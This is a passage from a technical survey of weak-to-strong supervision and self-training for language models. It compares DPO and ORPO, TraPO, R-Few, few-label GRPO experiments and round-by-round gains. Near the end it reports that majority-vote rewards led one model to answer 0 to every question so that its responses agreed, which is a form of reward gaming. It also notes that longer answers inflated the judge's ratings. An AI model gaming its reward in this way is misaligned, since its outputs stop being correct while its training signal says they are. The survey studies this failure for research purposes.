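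5. On GSM8K they repeat the process once, comparing new answers from the version trained on the small model's solutions with those from the version trained on the large model's own.

The preference stage starts from the version of the large model trained on both kinds of solution. This model answers each question ten times, and the question is kept only if at least six answers match. That majority answer counts as correct. Each preference pair combines a solution from the small model with one from the large model. If the small model's answer matches the majority, its solution is the chosen one, and the rejected one is a minority solution from the large model. If it doesn't match, the small model's solution is rejected and one of the majority solutions is chosen.

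In one of their questions, John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has 10. The small model leaves out the doubling, adds 10 and 5, and gets 15. The large model's majority solutions double the 10 first and get 25. Training on this pair of solutions therefore mostly teaches the doubling step.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. ORPO is an alternative to DPO.

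| | Gemma-2b | Llama2-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 25.17% | 33.81% | 59.51% |
| Llama2-70b after SFT on all the small model's solutions | 29.04% | 42.38% | 61.33% |
| Best version from the agreement stage | 60.12% | 63.76% | 68.39% |
| Version that enters the preference stage | 56.03% | 62.62% | 68.39% |
| After DPO | 64.52% | 66.19% | 70.96% |
| After ORPO | 63.91% | 68.16% | 72.18% |

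Yang and colleagues' figures for performance gap recovered (PGR) imply a ceiling of about 72%. Given that ceiling, plain imitation with Gemma-2b as the supervisor recovered 8% of the gap, and the two stages together recovered about 84%.

Gemma-2b accounts for only part of the result. Llama2-70b scored 56.48% before any training when its prompt included four of Gemma-2b's solutions, compared with 18.35% when the prompt had no examples but told it to think step by step. So four unreliable solutions were enough to bring out most of an ability the large model already had, and the agreement stage added less than four points. A more carefully chosen set of four raised the prompted score to 64.06%, about the same as both training stages achieved with the original set. Yang and colleagues leave open how to choose good examples without labels.

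The agreement filter was much more useful for the small model's solutions than for the large model's. In the first pass with Gemma-2b, it raised accuracy from 29.04% to 42.91% when the training data was Gemma's solutions, but only from 58.61% to 59.21% when it was Llama2-70b's. Selecting solutions by the answer key instead would have given 46.40% and 63.86%. About 90% of the final answers that passed the filter on GSM8K were right, but GPT-4o rated the reasoning as free of errors in between 72.5% and 80.1% of the solutions.

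The preference stage starts from a version that, with Gemma-2b, was four points less accurate than the best one from the agreement stage. It starts there because this version more often produced at least one correct solution in ten attempts (its pass@10 was 85.14%, compared with 80.14% for the more accurate version), and because its solutions were more varied, which made it easier to find contrasting ones. DPO then raised its accuracy by 8.49 points, but the result was only 4.40 points above the best version from the agreement stage.

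### Pairs from the large model alone

Yang and colleagues also built pairs entirely from the large model's own answers, with a majority solution as the chosen half and a minority solution as the rejected half. In the experiment with Llama2-7b as the small model, DPO on these pairs lowered accuracy from 62.62% to 62.40%, a negligible change of 0.22 points, or three questions. When the pairs included the small model's solutions, accuracy rose by 3.57 points.

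Their explanation is that, without true answers, "chosen" and "rejected" mean only the model's more frequent and less frequent answers. The model already favours its most frequent answer, so training it to prefer that answer adds little. A small model's mistakes are not part of this ranking and can give the large model an error to avoid.

This explanation is plausible but must be incomplete, because Prasad and colleagues got a large gain on GSM8K from similar pairs. Their loss differed from plain DPO, but a perhaps more important difference is that they started from a base model, while Yang and colleagues' model had already had two passes of SFT on filtered solutions. Self-made pairs may help only until the model reliably gives its majority answer.

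### Why ORPO helped where DPO did harm

On MATH, DPO lowered accuracy with all three small models, and ORPO raised it.

| Small model | Before the preference stage | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 14.0% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemma-2b | 14.2% | 11.6% | 16.0% |
| Mistral-7b | 14.8% | 13.4% | 17.0% |

(Another of their tables swaps the starting scores for Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b. With the scores swapped, DPO still lowers accuracy and ORPO still raises it.)

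ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, combines SFT on the chosen answer with a preference term, and it has no reference model. Let p̄(y) be the model's average probability per token for answer y (the geometric mean), and let the odds of y be p̄(y)/(1 − p̄(y)). The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\ln \bar p(y_w) \;-\; \lambda \ln \sigma\!\left(\ln \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

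The first term is small only if the chosen answer is probable. The second term, which is weighted by λ, is small if the chosen answer is much more probable than the rejected one. DPO has no term like the first to keep the chosen answer probable.

Suppose both answers are 100 tokens long, and training lowers p̄ from 0.8 to 0.7 for the chosen answer and from 0.7 to 0.5 for the rejected one. The chosen answer as a whole becomes about 600,000 times less probable. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.12, because the rejected answer's probability falls by an even larger factor. With λ at 0.5, the ORPO loss rises from 0.45 to 0.54, so ORPO training would discourage this change.

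Yang and colleagues cite other work attributing DPO's losses on MATH to this missing regularisation. They don't report the probabilities from their own runs, so it is unclear whether the chosen answers became less probable. The preference data for MATH was worse than for GSM8K, since the large model's majority answer is less reliable on competition problems. ORPO's extra term doesn't check correctness either. If it helped, it probably did so by keeping the model close to solutions it could already write.

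The evidence is also weaker than it looks in the table. With 500 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so no single rise or fall means much. The gap between DPO and ORPO is more convincing because it is 3.0 to 4.4 points and in the same direction each time. But Yang and colleagues tried three values of ORPO's weight and list only one setting for DPO, so some of the gap could come from the extra tuning.

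### A test without true solutions

All the small models so far had learned from true solutions to similar problems. For a more realistic test, Yang and colleagues skipped that training and used OlympicArena, a set of olympiad-level problems. They used Llama3-8b-instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, to supervise the base model Llama3-70b on 6,020 questions that came without answers.

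SFT on all the small model's solutions gave 12.46%, and the full method gave 15.65%. The test set has only 313 questions, so these are 39 and 49 correct answers. The standard error of a score near 15.65% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1565 \times 0.8435}{313}} \approx 0.021$$

or about two points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.8 points, not much less than the difference of 3.19. Both models answered the same questions, which usually reduces the error. Even so, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if there were no more than about 26 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The result is encouraging, but it could easily be luck.

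The agreement stage contributed nothing measurable here. The model that entered the preference stage scored 11.82%, exactly what the small model scored by itself.

Yang and colleagues moved to harder questions because prompting alone already brought out most of what Llama3-70b could do on GSM8K and MATH. Fine-tuning added little or even hurt performance. A small model's solutions were therefore much less useful to Llama3-70b than to Llama2-70b, at least on those two datasets.

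### A limit on relabelled answers

In label refinement, a step in the agreement stage, developers show the large model some weak answers, have it write new ones, and train it on those. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the new answers keep an error that more data can't remove.

They treat a model as a mixture of "concepts", which are hidden ways of responding, such as working carefully through a problem or guessing. Ideal fine-tuning would leave the concepts alone and only change how often the model uses each one. Refined labels then follow the distribution

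$$q_{\text{refined}}(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(y \mid x, k)\,\hat q(k \mid x)$$

Here p(y | x, k) is the chance that the large model gives answer y to question x under concept k, and q̂(k | x) is the weight it puts on concept k after reading the weak examples. The ideal labels follow the same formula but use the correct weights, q(k | x). A few weak examples rarely rule out the wrong concepts completely, so some refined labels come from those concepts.

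Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time when it works carefully and 30% of the time when it guesses, and the weak examples lead it to work carefully on 90% of questions. The refined labels are then right 75% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3), compared with 80% if the model always worked carefully. Ten times as many questions would give ten times as many labels, but still only 75% of them would be right.

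Training directly on the weak model's answers also leaves a lasting error. In this framework, avoiding both errors requires a different procedure. It estimates the concepts from the large model's answers and their proportions from the weak model's answers, then matches the two. Somerstep and colleagues describe this procedure as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

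They tried a simple version of it by teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona from the answers of four small models. Training directly on those answers made GPT-4o-mini less accurate. Refinement preserved its accuracy but transferred only part of the persona, while the matching procedure preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. On GSM8K, they compared only the two practical methods, and refinement did better than direct training but worse than training on GPT-4o's answers.

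The proof leaves out the agreement filter and the preference stage of Yang and colleagues' method. It also assumes that the large model already has the right concept, so it applies only to bringing out an existing ability.

### Small models that reason at length

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) returns to plain imitation with a different kind of small model. Its teachers are Qwen2.5 models that had already gone through reinforcement learning to write long rationales. They solve MATH problems, and a larger Qwen2.5 model trains on their solutions by SFT. These are the results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the student:

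| Training of the 7B student | MATH | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.20% | 30.71% |
| All solutions from the 0.5B teacher | 52.00% | 31.79% |
| Only its correct solutions | 69.20% | 41.65% |
| All solutions from the 1.5B teacher | 71.20% | 45.57% |
| Only its correct solutions | 79.00% | 50.76% |
| Only its incorrect solutions | 70.20% | 43.77% |
| Reinforcement learning with known answers | 80.20% | 49.32% |

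The main claim is that weak supervision recovers about 94% of the gain from reinforcement learning at a fraction of the cost. That figure is for MATH, with the student trained on the 1.5B teacher's correct solutions, and selecting those requires an answer key. The teachers had also learned from known answers, so the method uses human labels twice. When incorrect solutions were not filtered out, the student's MATH score rose by 11.0 points instead of 18.8.

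The 1.5B teacher scores 59.0% on MATH, barely below the student. The 0.5B teacher scores 32.2%, which makes it a much better test of weak supervision, and imitating all its solutions lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. Yang and colleagues had found the same problem on MATH, where SFT on all of Gemma-2b's solutions left Llama2-70b at 10.0%, below Gemma-2b's own 11.6%.

Training on only the 1.5B teacher's incorrect solutions helped the student almost as much as training on all of its solutions, which suggests that the student mainly learned how to approach problems. In one example, the student's solution grew from 307 tokens to 984 after training. A 1.5B teacher trained to reason at length was also more useful on MATH than a 32B teacher without that training (71.2% against 67.2%). Some of the improvement may just be better formatting, because the untrained student scored 14.14%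 on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice science test where guessing would give 25%. A model that already writes long, well-formatted rationales would have less to learn from such a teacher.

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* also reports "reasoning gap recovered", a metric that works like PGR with the reinforcement-learning student as the ceiling. The metric fails when that student scores below the teacher, as happened on GPQA with the 0.5B teacher. There, a student with 30.81% accuracy gets a recovery of 28.53%, while one with only 28.79% accuracy gets 85.59%, so the raw accuracies are more reliable.

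### When the weaker model is an earlier version

Tong and colleagues give much the same motive as Burns and colleagues, which is that people can't supply many confident answers once questions become too hard. But in Tong and colleagues' loop, the weaker model is an earlier version of the stronger one, and this changes which of these findings apply.

Training a model to imitate its earlier version is unlikely to work, because the earlier version knows little that the later one doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses complementary knowledge to examine how a student with 60% accuracy and a teacher with 70% can produce a model with 75%. On that account, the two models have to be good at different things. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, so a student no larger than its supervisor would probably copy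 more. Self-reinforcement avoids this danger by using the earlier version's answers only as rejected answers.

The agreement filter may still help, even though two versions of one model share many mistakes. In the second pass on GSM8K, Yang and colleagues compared two copies of Llama2-70b that had trained on different solutions to the same questions. After SFT on the answers that matched, both copies were 0.8 to 3.8 points more accurate with all three small models. Most of these gains are within the margin of error, but all six are in the same direction. Training the copies on different data seems to have kept them different enough for agreement to be a useful sign that an answer is correct. Consecutive versions in self-reinforcement are not separated in this way, since each trains on text the previous one wrote.

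The usefulness of preference pairs probably depends on how much the two models' answers differ. A base model writes so differently from its fine-tuned version that it can serve as a separate small model, which fits the large gain in the first round of self-reinforcement. Later rounds compare two trained versions, so they should come closer to the pairs from one model that gave −0.22 points. Tong and colleagues' second round still added 9.71 points, so either their two versions still differed a lot or judging detects contrasts that voting misses. Repeating that round with a separate small model's answers in place of the earlier version's would help to tell which.

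ORPO's advantage should carry over most easily, because it depends on the loss, not on the source of the answers. Many of the chosen answers on MATH were wrong, and most of those in self-reinforcement probably were too. Tong and colleagues describe no SFT term in their preference training, and adding one would be an easy safeguard.

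## How many labelled examples are needed?

Tong and colleagues used all 6,400 of their labelled questions before the loop started and none afterwards. Labels can serve three purposes in self-training, and the number needed depends on the purpose:

- Teaching the task: SFT on labelled questions gets the model to attempt the right kind of problem and to set out its answer properly.
- Calibrating the filter: developers use known answers to work out which of the model's unchecked answers they can trust.
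- Correcting the loop: the model keeps training on questions with known answers in every round, alongside the questions without.

Calibration can require few labelled examples. Developers can hold back some labelled questions, run the filter on them and count how often it selects a correct answer. The standard error of that share is at most 5 percentage points with 100 questions, 2.2 with 500 and 1.6 with 1,000, however many unlabelled questions the loop uses. Tong and colleagues could have held back 500 questions, 8% of their seed set, and estimated the filter's accuracy in each round.

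The number of labelled examples needed for the other two purposes is harder to estimate without experiments. Several recent experiments use reinforcement learning rather than DPO on pairs from two models. Their usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a question and gives each a reward, usually 1 or 0. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable. In the standard version, a response's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every weight is zero and the question contributes nothing to training.

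### Using 1,000 labels to choose unlabelled questions

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, use labels both to correct the loop and to calibrate the filter. On a labelled question, a response earns a reward if it matches the known answer. On an unlabelled question, it earns a reward if it matches the majority answer. Because the majority can be wrong, TraPO admits only unlabelled questions on which the model's progress resembles its progress on the labelled ones:

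1. In each pass through the data, the model writes eight responses to every question. A labelled question's pass rate is the share of responses that match the known answer. For an unlabelled question, it is the share that match the majority answer.
2. During a warm-up of several passes, the model trains only on labelled questions, while the developers record the pass rates of both kinds.
3. Each question now has a trajectory, which is the list of its pass rates so far. The average trajectory of the labelled questions serves as the reference.
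4. The developers calculate how similar each unlabelled question's trajectory is to the reference.
5. They admit the most similar 10% of the unlabelled questions, along with any others above a threshold. The trajectories of the admitted questions then count towards the reference too.

The warm-up matters because the model learns only from the labelled questions during this stage. If agreement on an unlabelled question rises at the same pace, what the model is learning probably applies there too. Agreement on a wrong answer can also rise, so this is not proof. But when Yang, Zhu and colleagues calculated trajectories from the true answers, the most similar tenth of the questions did over 40% better than the least similar tenth. Trajectories based on majority answers, the only kind available in practice, also correlated strongly with accuracy.

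The measure of similarity is the cosine between two lists of pass rates:

$$\text{sim}(u) = \frac{\sum_t P_u^{(t)}\,\bar P^{(t)}}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(P_u^{(t)}\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t \big(\bar P^{(t)}\big)^2}}$$

Here P_u is the pass rate of unlabelled question u, P̄ is the reference and t indexes the passes. Suppose the reference is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 over three passes. A question with pass rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.625 has a similarity of almost 1. A question whose pass rate falls from 0.875 to 0.375 and then 0.25 still has a similarity of 0.70, because all the numbers are positive.

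This makes the printed formula very lenient. At least one of the eight responses gives the majority answer, unless none of them contains an answer. The similarity then cannot fall below about 0.44 if the reference stays between 0.3 and 0.7. Yang, Zhu and colleagues list a threshold of 0.4 for their main runs, which would admit every question. But the threshold made a clear difference in their tests, with 42.6% accuracy at 0.5 and 39.4% at 0.1, so the code probably calculates something slightly different from the printed formula.

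The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model whose developer had given it extra training on mathematics.

| Training | Labelled questions | Unlabelled questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 19.0% |
| Best label-free method | 0 | 45,000 | 38.3% |
| Known answers only | 1,000 | 0 | 39.4% |
| Best simple combination | 1,000 | 3,000 | 40.0% |
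| TraPO | 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6% |
| Known answers only | 4,000 | 0 | 43.1% |
| TraPO | 4,000 | 12,000 | 45.6% |
| Known answers only | 45,000 | 0 | 45.5% |

The first 1,000 labels add 20.4 points, and the next 44,000 add only 6.1. With TraPO, adding 3,000 unlabelled questions to 1,000 labelled ones gains 3.2 points, compared with 3.7 for adding 3,000 more labelled questions. Pseudo-labels can therefore be almost as useful as real labels, but only with a good filter. Unlabelled questions add at most 0.6 points in the simple combinations, which use labels to correct the loop but not to calibrate the filter.

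With 4,000 labels, TraPO matched training on 45,000. Its 0.1-point lead is not meaningful, because repeated runs of the smaller TraPO setting varied by about 0.4 points. TraPO scored lower on two of the mathematics tests and tied on a third, although Yang, Zhu and colleagues claim that it did better on every benchmark. They also suggest that more passes over a small, selected set can work better than fewer passes over a large one, so the labels may not explain the whole result.

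They also varied the share of labelled questions. The number of labels is in brackets.

| Questions in total | 12.5% labelled | 25% labelled | 50% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.7% (125) | 40.6% (250) | 39.1% (500) |
| 2,000 | 40.7% (250) | 41.0% (500) | 41.5% (1,000) |
| 4,000 | 41.7% (500) | 42.6% (1,000) | 43.8% (2,000) |
| 16,000 | 44.1% (2,000) | 45.6% (4,000) | 45.9% (8,000) |

TraPO with 125 labels did about as well as ordinary training with 1,000 labels. Adding unlabelled questions helped less when there were already many labels. With 2,000 labels, going from 2,000 to 14,000 unlabelled questions added only 0.3 points.

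These counts exclude the validation set that Yang, Zhu and colleagues used to pick the best checkpoint (saved version) of each model. A developer with only 125 labels would have to set some aside for validation or guess when to stop training.

Results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were much weaker. With 1,000 labelled mathematics questions and 1,000 unlabelled questions from other subjects, TraPO raised the model's average mathematics score from 17.1% to 20.7%. Majority-vote training without labels reached 19.5%, and training with known answers for all 2,000 questions reached 20.2%. Yang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that labels are a poor guide to the unlabelled questions if training on the labels brings little improvement, and they recommend TraPO mainly for models that respond well to such training.

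Another way to correct the loop is to use a stronger model as a judge. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, reward a small model for correct answers on labelled questions and, on unlabelled ones, for reasoning that a larger model judges correct. The larger model is asked whether the reasoning is right, and the reward depends on the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". Using both rewards improved accuracy by 5 to 10 points over using known answers alone for models with under a billion parameters, but by only about 1.5 points for a model with 6.7 billion. The researchers report that the labels stabilised the judge's rewards. Because the judge is a stronger outside model, this isn't strictly self-training.

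### Labels for a model that writes its own questions

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, a method in which the model also writes most of the questions. Two copies of one base model train in turn, one as a question generator and the other as a solver. R-Few corrects this loop with about 2,300 or 11,600 human examples, a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, which is a set of 232,000 questions and answers from the web.

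The generator writes each new question after a prompt with between zero and five human examples. Its reward is

$$R(q) = 1 - 2\,\big|\hat p(q) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big| - \text{a penalty for repetition}$$

where p̂(q) is the solver's success rate on question q over eight responses, and the majority answer stands in for the correct one. Without the penalty, a question earns 1 if four of the eight responses succeed and only 0.25 if seven do. The generator therefore learns to write questions at the edge of the solver's ability. (Yu and colleagues also describe a term that rewards similarity to the human examples, but their printed formula leaves it out.)

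The solver trains on both generated and human questions of medium difficulty, with a cut-off of 30% to 70%. Human examples have extra weight. The table shows average scores for two sizes of Qwen3 on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Method | Human material in training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | None (running code checks the answers) | 46.9 | 52.8 |
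| SPICE | A large collection of documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, 5% of the human data worked as well as all of it. For the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Few still scored 3.6 points below General-Reasoner, so the larger model seems to need fewer examples. SPICE did better than R-Few on the smaller model by taking its questions and answers from documents, so ordinary human text can apparently replace some labelled examples. However, Yu and colleagues took the SPICE and Absolute Zero scores from another paper rather than running those methods themselves.

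R-Zero is the closest comparison to R-Few, but the two methods differ in how they select questions as well as in their use of human examples. Both aim for questions of medium difficulty, but R-Few also ranks generated and human questions together during training and selects from the combined set. On the five mathematics tests, the 8B model averaged 71.0 with R-Few, 69.1 with R-Few without this selection step, and 67.6 with R-Zero. The selection step could account for part of the 3.4-point difference between R-Few and R-Zero. None of the three ablations removes the human examples, so their contribution is uncertain.

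The human examples may matter most for keeping the generated questions sensible. In R-Zero, a measure of question diversity based on distinct word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later rose mainly because the questions became extremely long, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs. With R-Few, diversity and length stayed stable. Questions became harder for the base model under both methods, but Yu and colleagues attribute much of the added difficulty in R-Zero to length.

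The subject of the examples in a small set also affects what the model gets better at. Human examples from one subject generally helped most on test questions in that subject, while mathematics examples helped across the widest range of subjects.

### Learning from eight problems

Rahman and colleagues tested an extreme form of correction, with as few as eight labelled problems and no unlabelled ones. They trained models by GRPO on 8, 32, 64, 512 or 2,048 problems. With eight problems, each batch included every problem eight times, and the model wrote eight responses to each copy. Over the 496 updates of a run, that made almost 32,000 graded responses per problem, so training with so few labels still took a great deal of computation.

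Selecting these problems required more than eight labels. Rahman and colleagues first had each model answer every problem in a larger set 16 times, and kept the problems with at least one correct and one wrong response. They then sampled across levels of difficulty.

Learning is taken to stop at saturation, the first update at which the average reward on the training problems reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. Learning with GRPO slows down at that point because, when nearly all responses to a problem are correct, their weights are close to zero. The table shows the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from the start of training to saturation.

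| Model | Saturation step, 8 mathematics problems | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on MATH-500 from 8 science problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 25.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | 32.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | 7.3 points |

(An appendix gives 42.6 points instead of 32.1 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.)

For the Qwen models, eight mathematics problems worked almost as well as 2,048. Llama needed at least 512 for what Rahman and colleagues consider meaningful improvement. In their interpretation, a long rise in the training reward gives the model time to learn methods that work on other problems, while fast saturation means it has memorised the answers. That fits the contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama, but not the one between the two Qwen models, because Qwen2.5-1.5B gained more on MATH-500 than the mathematics version even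 though its reward saturated much earlier.

The last column of the table suggests another explanation for part of the gains. Eight science problems improved Qwen's mathematics about as much as eight mathematics problems did, so the model can't have learned much mathematics from them. It may mostly have learned to write out its reasoning and put the answer where the scoring program looks for it.

An appendix gives strong evidence that Qwen2.5-1.5B often failed to give a usable answer at all before training. After training on eight science problems, its pass@16 on a set of multiple-choice science questions rose by 60.5 points, so it must have started below 40%. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, where most have ten options, so sixteen blind guesses would include the right answer about 80% of the time.

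The Qwen models in effect learned the task from eight labels, although Rahman and colleagues gave them no separate SFT stage. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had already been trained on instructions, so it had less to learn. The difference between 29.7 and 10.8 points therefore reflects the models' starting points as well as how well they learn from few examples.

### Why reasoning traces mattered

Rahman and colleagues attribute Llama's fast saturation to low reasoning faithfulness, meaning its written steps often don't support its final answer. They had a language model label each answer as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with its reasoning. A wrong answer still counts as aligned if the reasoning leads to it. On mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did. A model that can reach a correct answer without valid reasoning can raise its reward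 by memorising the answers, which is easy when there are only eight.

Llama's responses to the mathematics problems were more varied than Qwen's, so lack of variety was not the problem. But faithfulness alone doesn't explain the results in other subjects, because all the models had high rates of aligned reasoning in science, and Qwen and Llama had similar rates on graph puzzles. Rahman and colleagues therefore measure variety among the aligned responses only. The model that learned best scored highest on this measure in every subject.

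The combined measure is flawed because it shows how evenly responses divide between approaches, but not how many approaches there are. Sixteen responses get the maximum score of 1 whether they split equally between two approaches or each take a different one.

A better test of the explanation is to change the model's reasoning before reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues taught the task to the base version of Llama-3.2-3B by fine-tuning it on 43,500 mathematics questions, using either long reasoning traces with correct final answers or just the final solutions. For some versions, they first continued pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then applied reinforcement learning with each of three weak sources of reward.

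| Preparation | 8 labelled problems | Majority-vote rewards | 70% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on solutions | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| SFT on reasoning traces | Modest gain | Modest gain | No meaningful gain |
| Mathematical text, then SFT on solutions | No substantial gain | No substantial gain | Modest gain |
| Mathematical text, then SFT on reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

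SFT on reasoning traces also raised faithfulness and delayed saturation, as the explanation predicts. It used almost four times as many tokens as SFT on solutions, so the extra text may have contributed. But when the model had only eight problems to learn from, even 52 billion tokens of mathematical text did not make up for the lack of reasoning traces.

The ready-made Instruct model did not improve in this experiment, although it had gained 10.8 points from eight problems in the earlier one. Rahman and colleagues had since raised the limit on response length from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, so part of the earlier gain may have come from learning to finish within the shorter limit.

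Llama thus learned from eight labels only after training on 43,500 worked solutions. Most of the human or outside help came earlier, and the total did not fall.

### Wrong labels and no labels

To test how much label quality matters, Rahman and colleagues trained on 2,048 problems and replaced some of the known answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Wrong labels on up to 30% of the problems made little difference in most cases. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong labels, while Llama did worse in both subjects once half were wrong. Llama's training reward in mathematics rose at almost the same rate however many labels were wrong, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

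Qwen's tolerance of wrong labels is less surprising given that eight correct labels were nearly enough for it. With 70% of the 2,048 labels wrong, more than 600 were still correct. The experiment shows that the wrong labels did not cancel the benefit, but it does not show that Qwen learned much from the correct ones.

Removing the known answers altogether was much more damaging. With 1,024 problems and majority-vote rewards, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving. Rewarding models for their own confidence eventually made all of them worse. Majority votes can reward wrong answers. One of Qwen2.5-3B's responses to a question about the amount of sucrose in a solution correctly calculates 68.4 grams but gives 0 as the final answer. All the other responses also ended in 0, so each earned the full reward. The model also gave 0 as its final answer to a question about a spinning wheel.

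A model can tolerate 70% wrong labels in a fixed answer key because the labels stay the same during training, so it can't increase its reward by changing them. Training on majority votes can fail because the votes depend on the model's own responses, and the easiest way to make those agree every time is to give every question the same answer. A small labelled set discourages this, because answering 0 earns no reward on a labelled question whose answer is 68.4.

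### What sets the number

The number of labelled examples that proved useful in these experiments ranges from eight to more than 10,000, and prior training seems to explain most of that range. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had already trained on about a trillion additional tokens of mathematics. A few labels are enough to bring out what such a model can do, and further labels add little. Llama needed either hundreds of labels or earlier training on tens of thousands of worked solutions.

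An answer key helps only on tasks the model sometimes gets right. The smaller models solved none of the graph puzzles in 16 attempts, so Rahman and colleagues could not train them on those puzzles. More answers of the same kind would not have changed that. Such a model first needs worked solutions or easier problems.

Labels also differ in how much information they contain. A final answer can be used to reward a correct response, but a reasoning trace can teach a model how to reach one. A few wrong labels do little harm to a model that already reasons well, but more to one that memorises easily. For a weak model, writing 500 careful reasoning traces may therefore be a better use of people's time than writing several thousand final answers, though none of these studies compares the two for the same labelling effort.

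Self-reinforcement is probably closer to the Llama case than to the Qwen one. LLaMA2-13b had no special training on puzzles and scored only 17.33% after SFT, which suggests it needs thousands of labels rather than dozens. This also makes Tong and colleagues' choice of rationales over bare answers look sensible.

The exact numbers don't carry over to DPO on model pairs, which uses data differently. Yang, Zhu and colleagues show that the two methods are related, because GRPO with rewards of 1 and 0 also trains the model to favour correct responses over wrong ones. But GRPO keeps sampling new responses and can check thousands of them against one known answer, while self-reinforcement produces at most one pair per question in each round, so eight questions would give at most eight pairs per round.

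TraPO's use of labels to guide the filter may transfer to other settings better than its exact numbers, since it scored 2.6 points higher than the best simple combination with the same 1,000 labels. A similar test of Tong and colleagues' loop could use 5,900 labels for SFT and 500 to check the filter, and compare the result with the original. Starting the loop from 800, 1,600 and 3,200 labels would show how much the size of the seed set matters.

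## Why do the gains level off?

Self-reinforcement gained almost as much in its second round as in its first, and the experiment ended after those two rounds. Other researchers have run similar loops for more rounds or measured each round more carefully, and in most of these loops the later rounds added less.

### Gains round by round

Only one of the two preference-training methods from January 2024 showed signs of reaching a limit. Yuan and colleagues trained three versions of their self-rewarding model, but the first came from SFT on the seed set, so they ran only two rounds of the loop. GPT-4 compared each version's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%, with no sign of a plateau. Chen and colleagues ran SPIN for four rounds. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, but the fourth round added only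 0.19 points, and they concluded that the model had reached a limit.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, ran two rounds of a loop much like STaR on Qwen3-4B. Each task gives the model two examples of a text change, such as shortening a full date to the year. The model writes a short program to make the same change to other texts. An interpreter runs the program on hidden examples and checks the output exactly, so no judge's mistakes enter the training data. Strozzi repeated the whole loop four times with different random seeds, which is unusual. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, and only 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the full loop.

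The table shows the gain from each round in percentage points (benchmark points for SPIN). Strozzi's figures are averages over the four runs.

| Loop | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding models | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | +5.44 | +5.06 | – | – |
| SPIN | Average of six benchmarks | +2.66 | +1.32 | +0.85 | +0.19 |
| Strozzi, easier tasks | Pass@8 | +7.2 | +1.9 | – | – |
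| Strozzi, harder tasks | Pass@8 | +5.1 | +2.8 | – | – |

Strozzi's loop may have plateaued on the easier tasks, where the second-round gain is too uncertain to distinguish from zero and one of the four runs got worse. On the harder tasks, all four runs improved again, but by less than before.

The self-rewarding model's steady improvement is less clear than it looks. Its answers more than doubled in average length between the first version and the third, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to get better ratings. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.27% to 59.29% and then to 57.70%. The two gains also came from different amounts of training, since the first round used 3,964 preference pairs and the second used 6,942. However, the researchers also preferred the later versions in blind comparisons on 50 prompts, so the gains aren't explained entirely by how GPT-4 judges answers.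 They expect the improvement to level off eventually.

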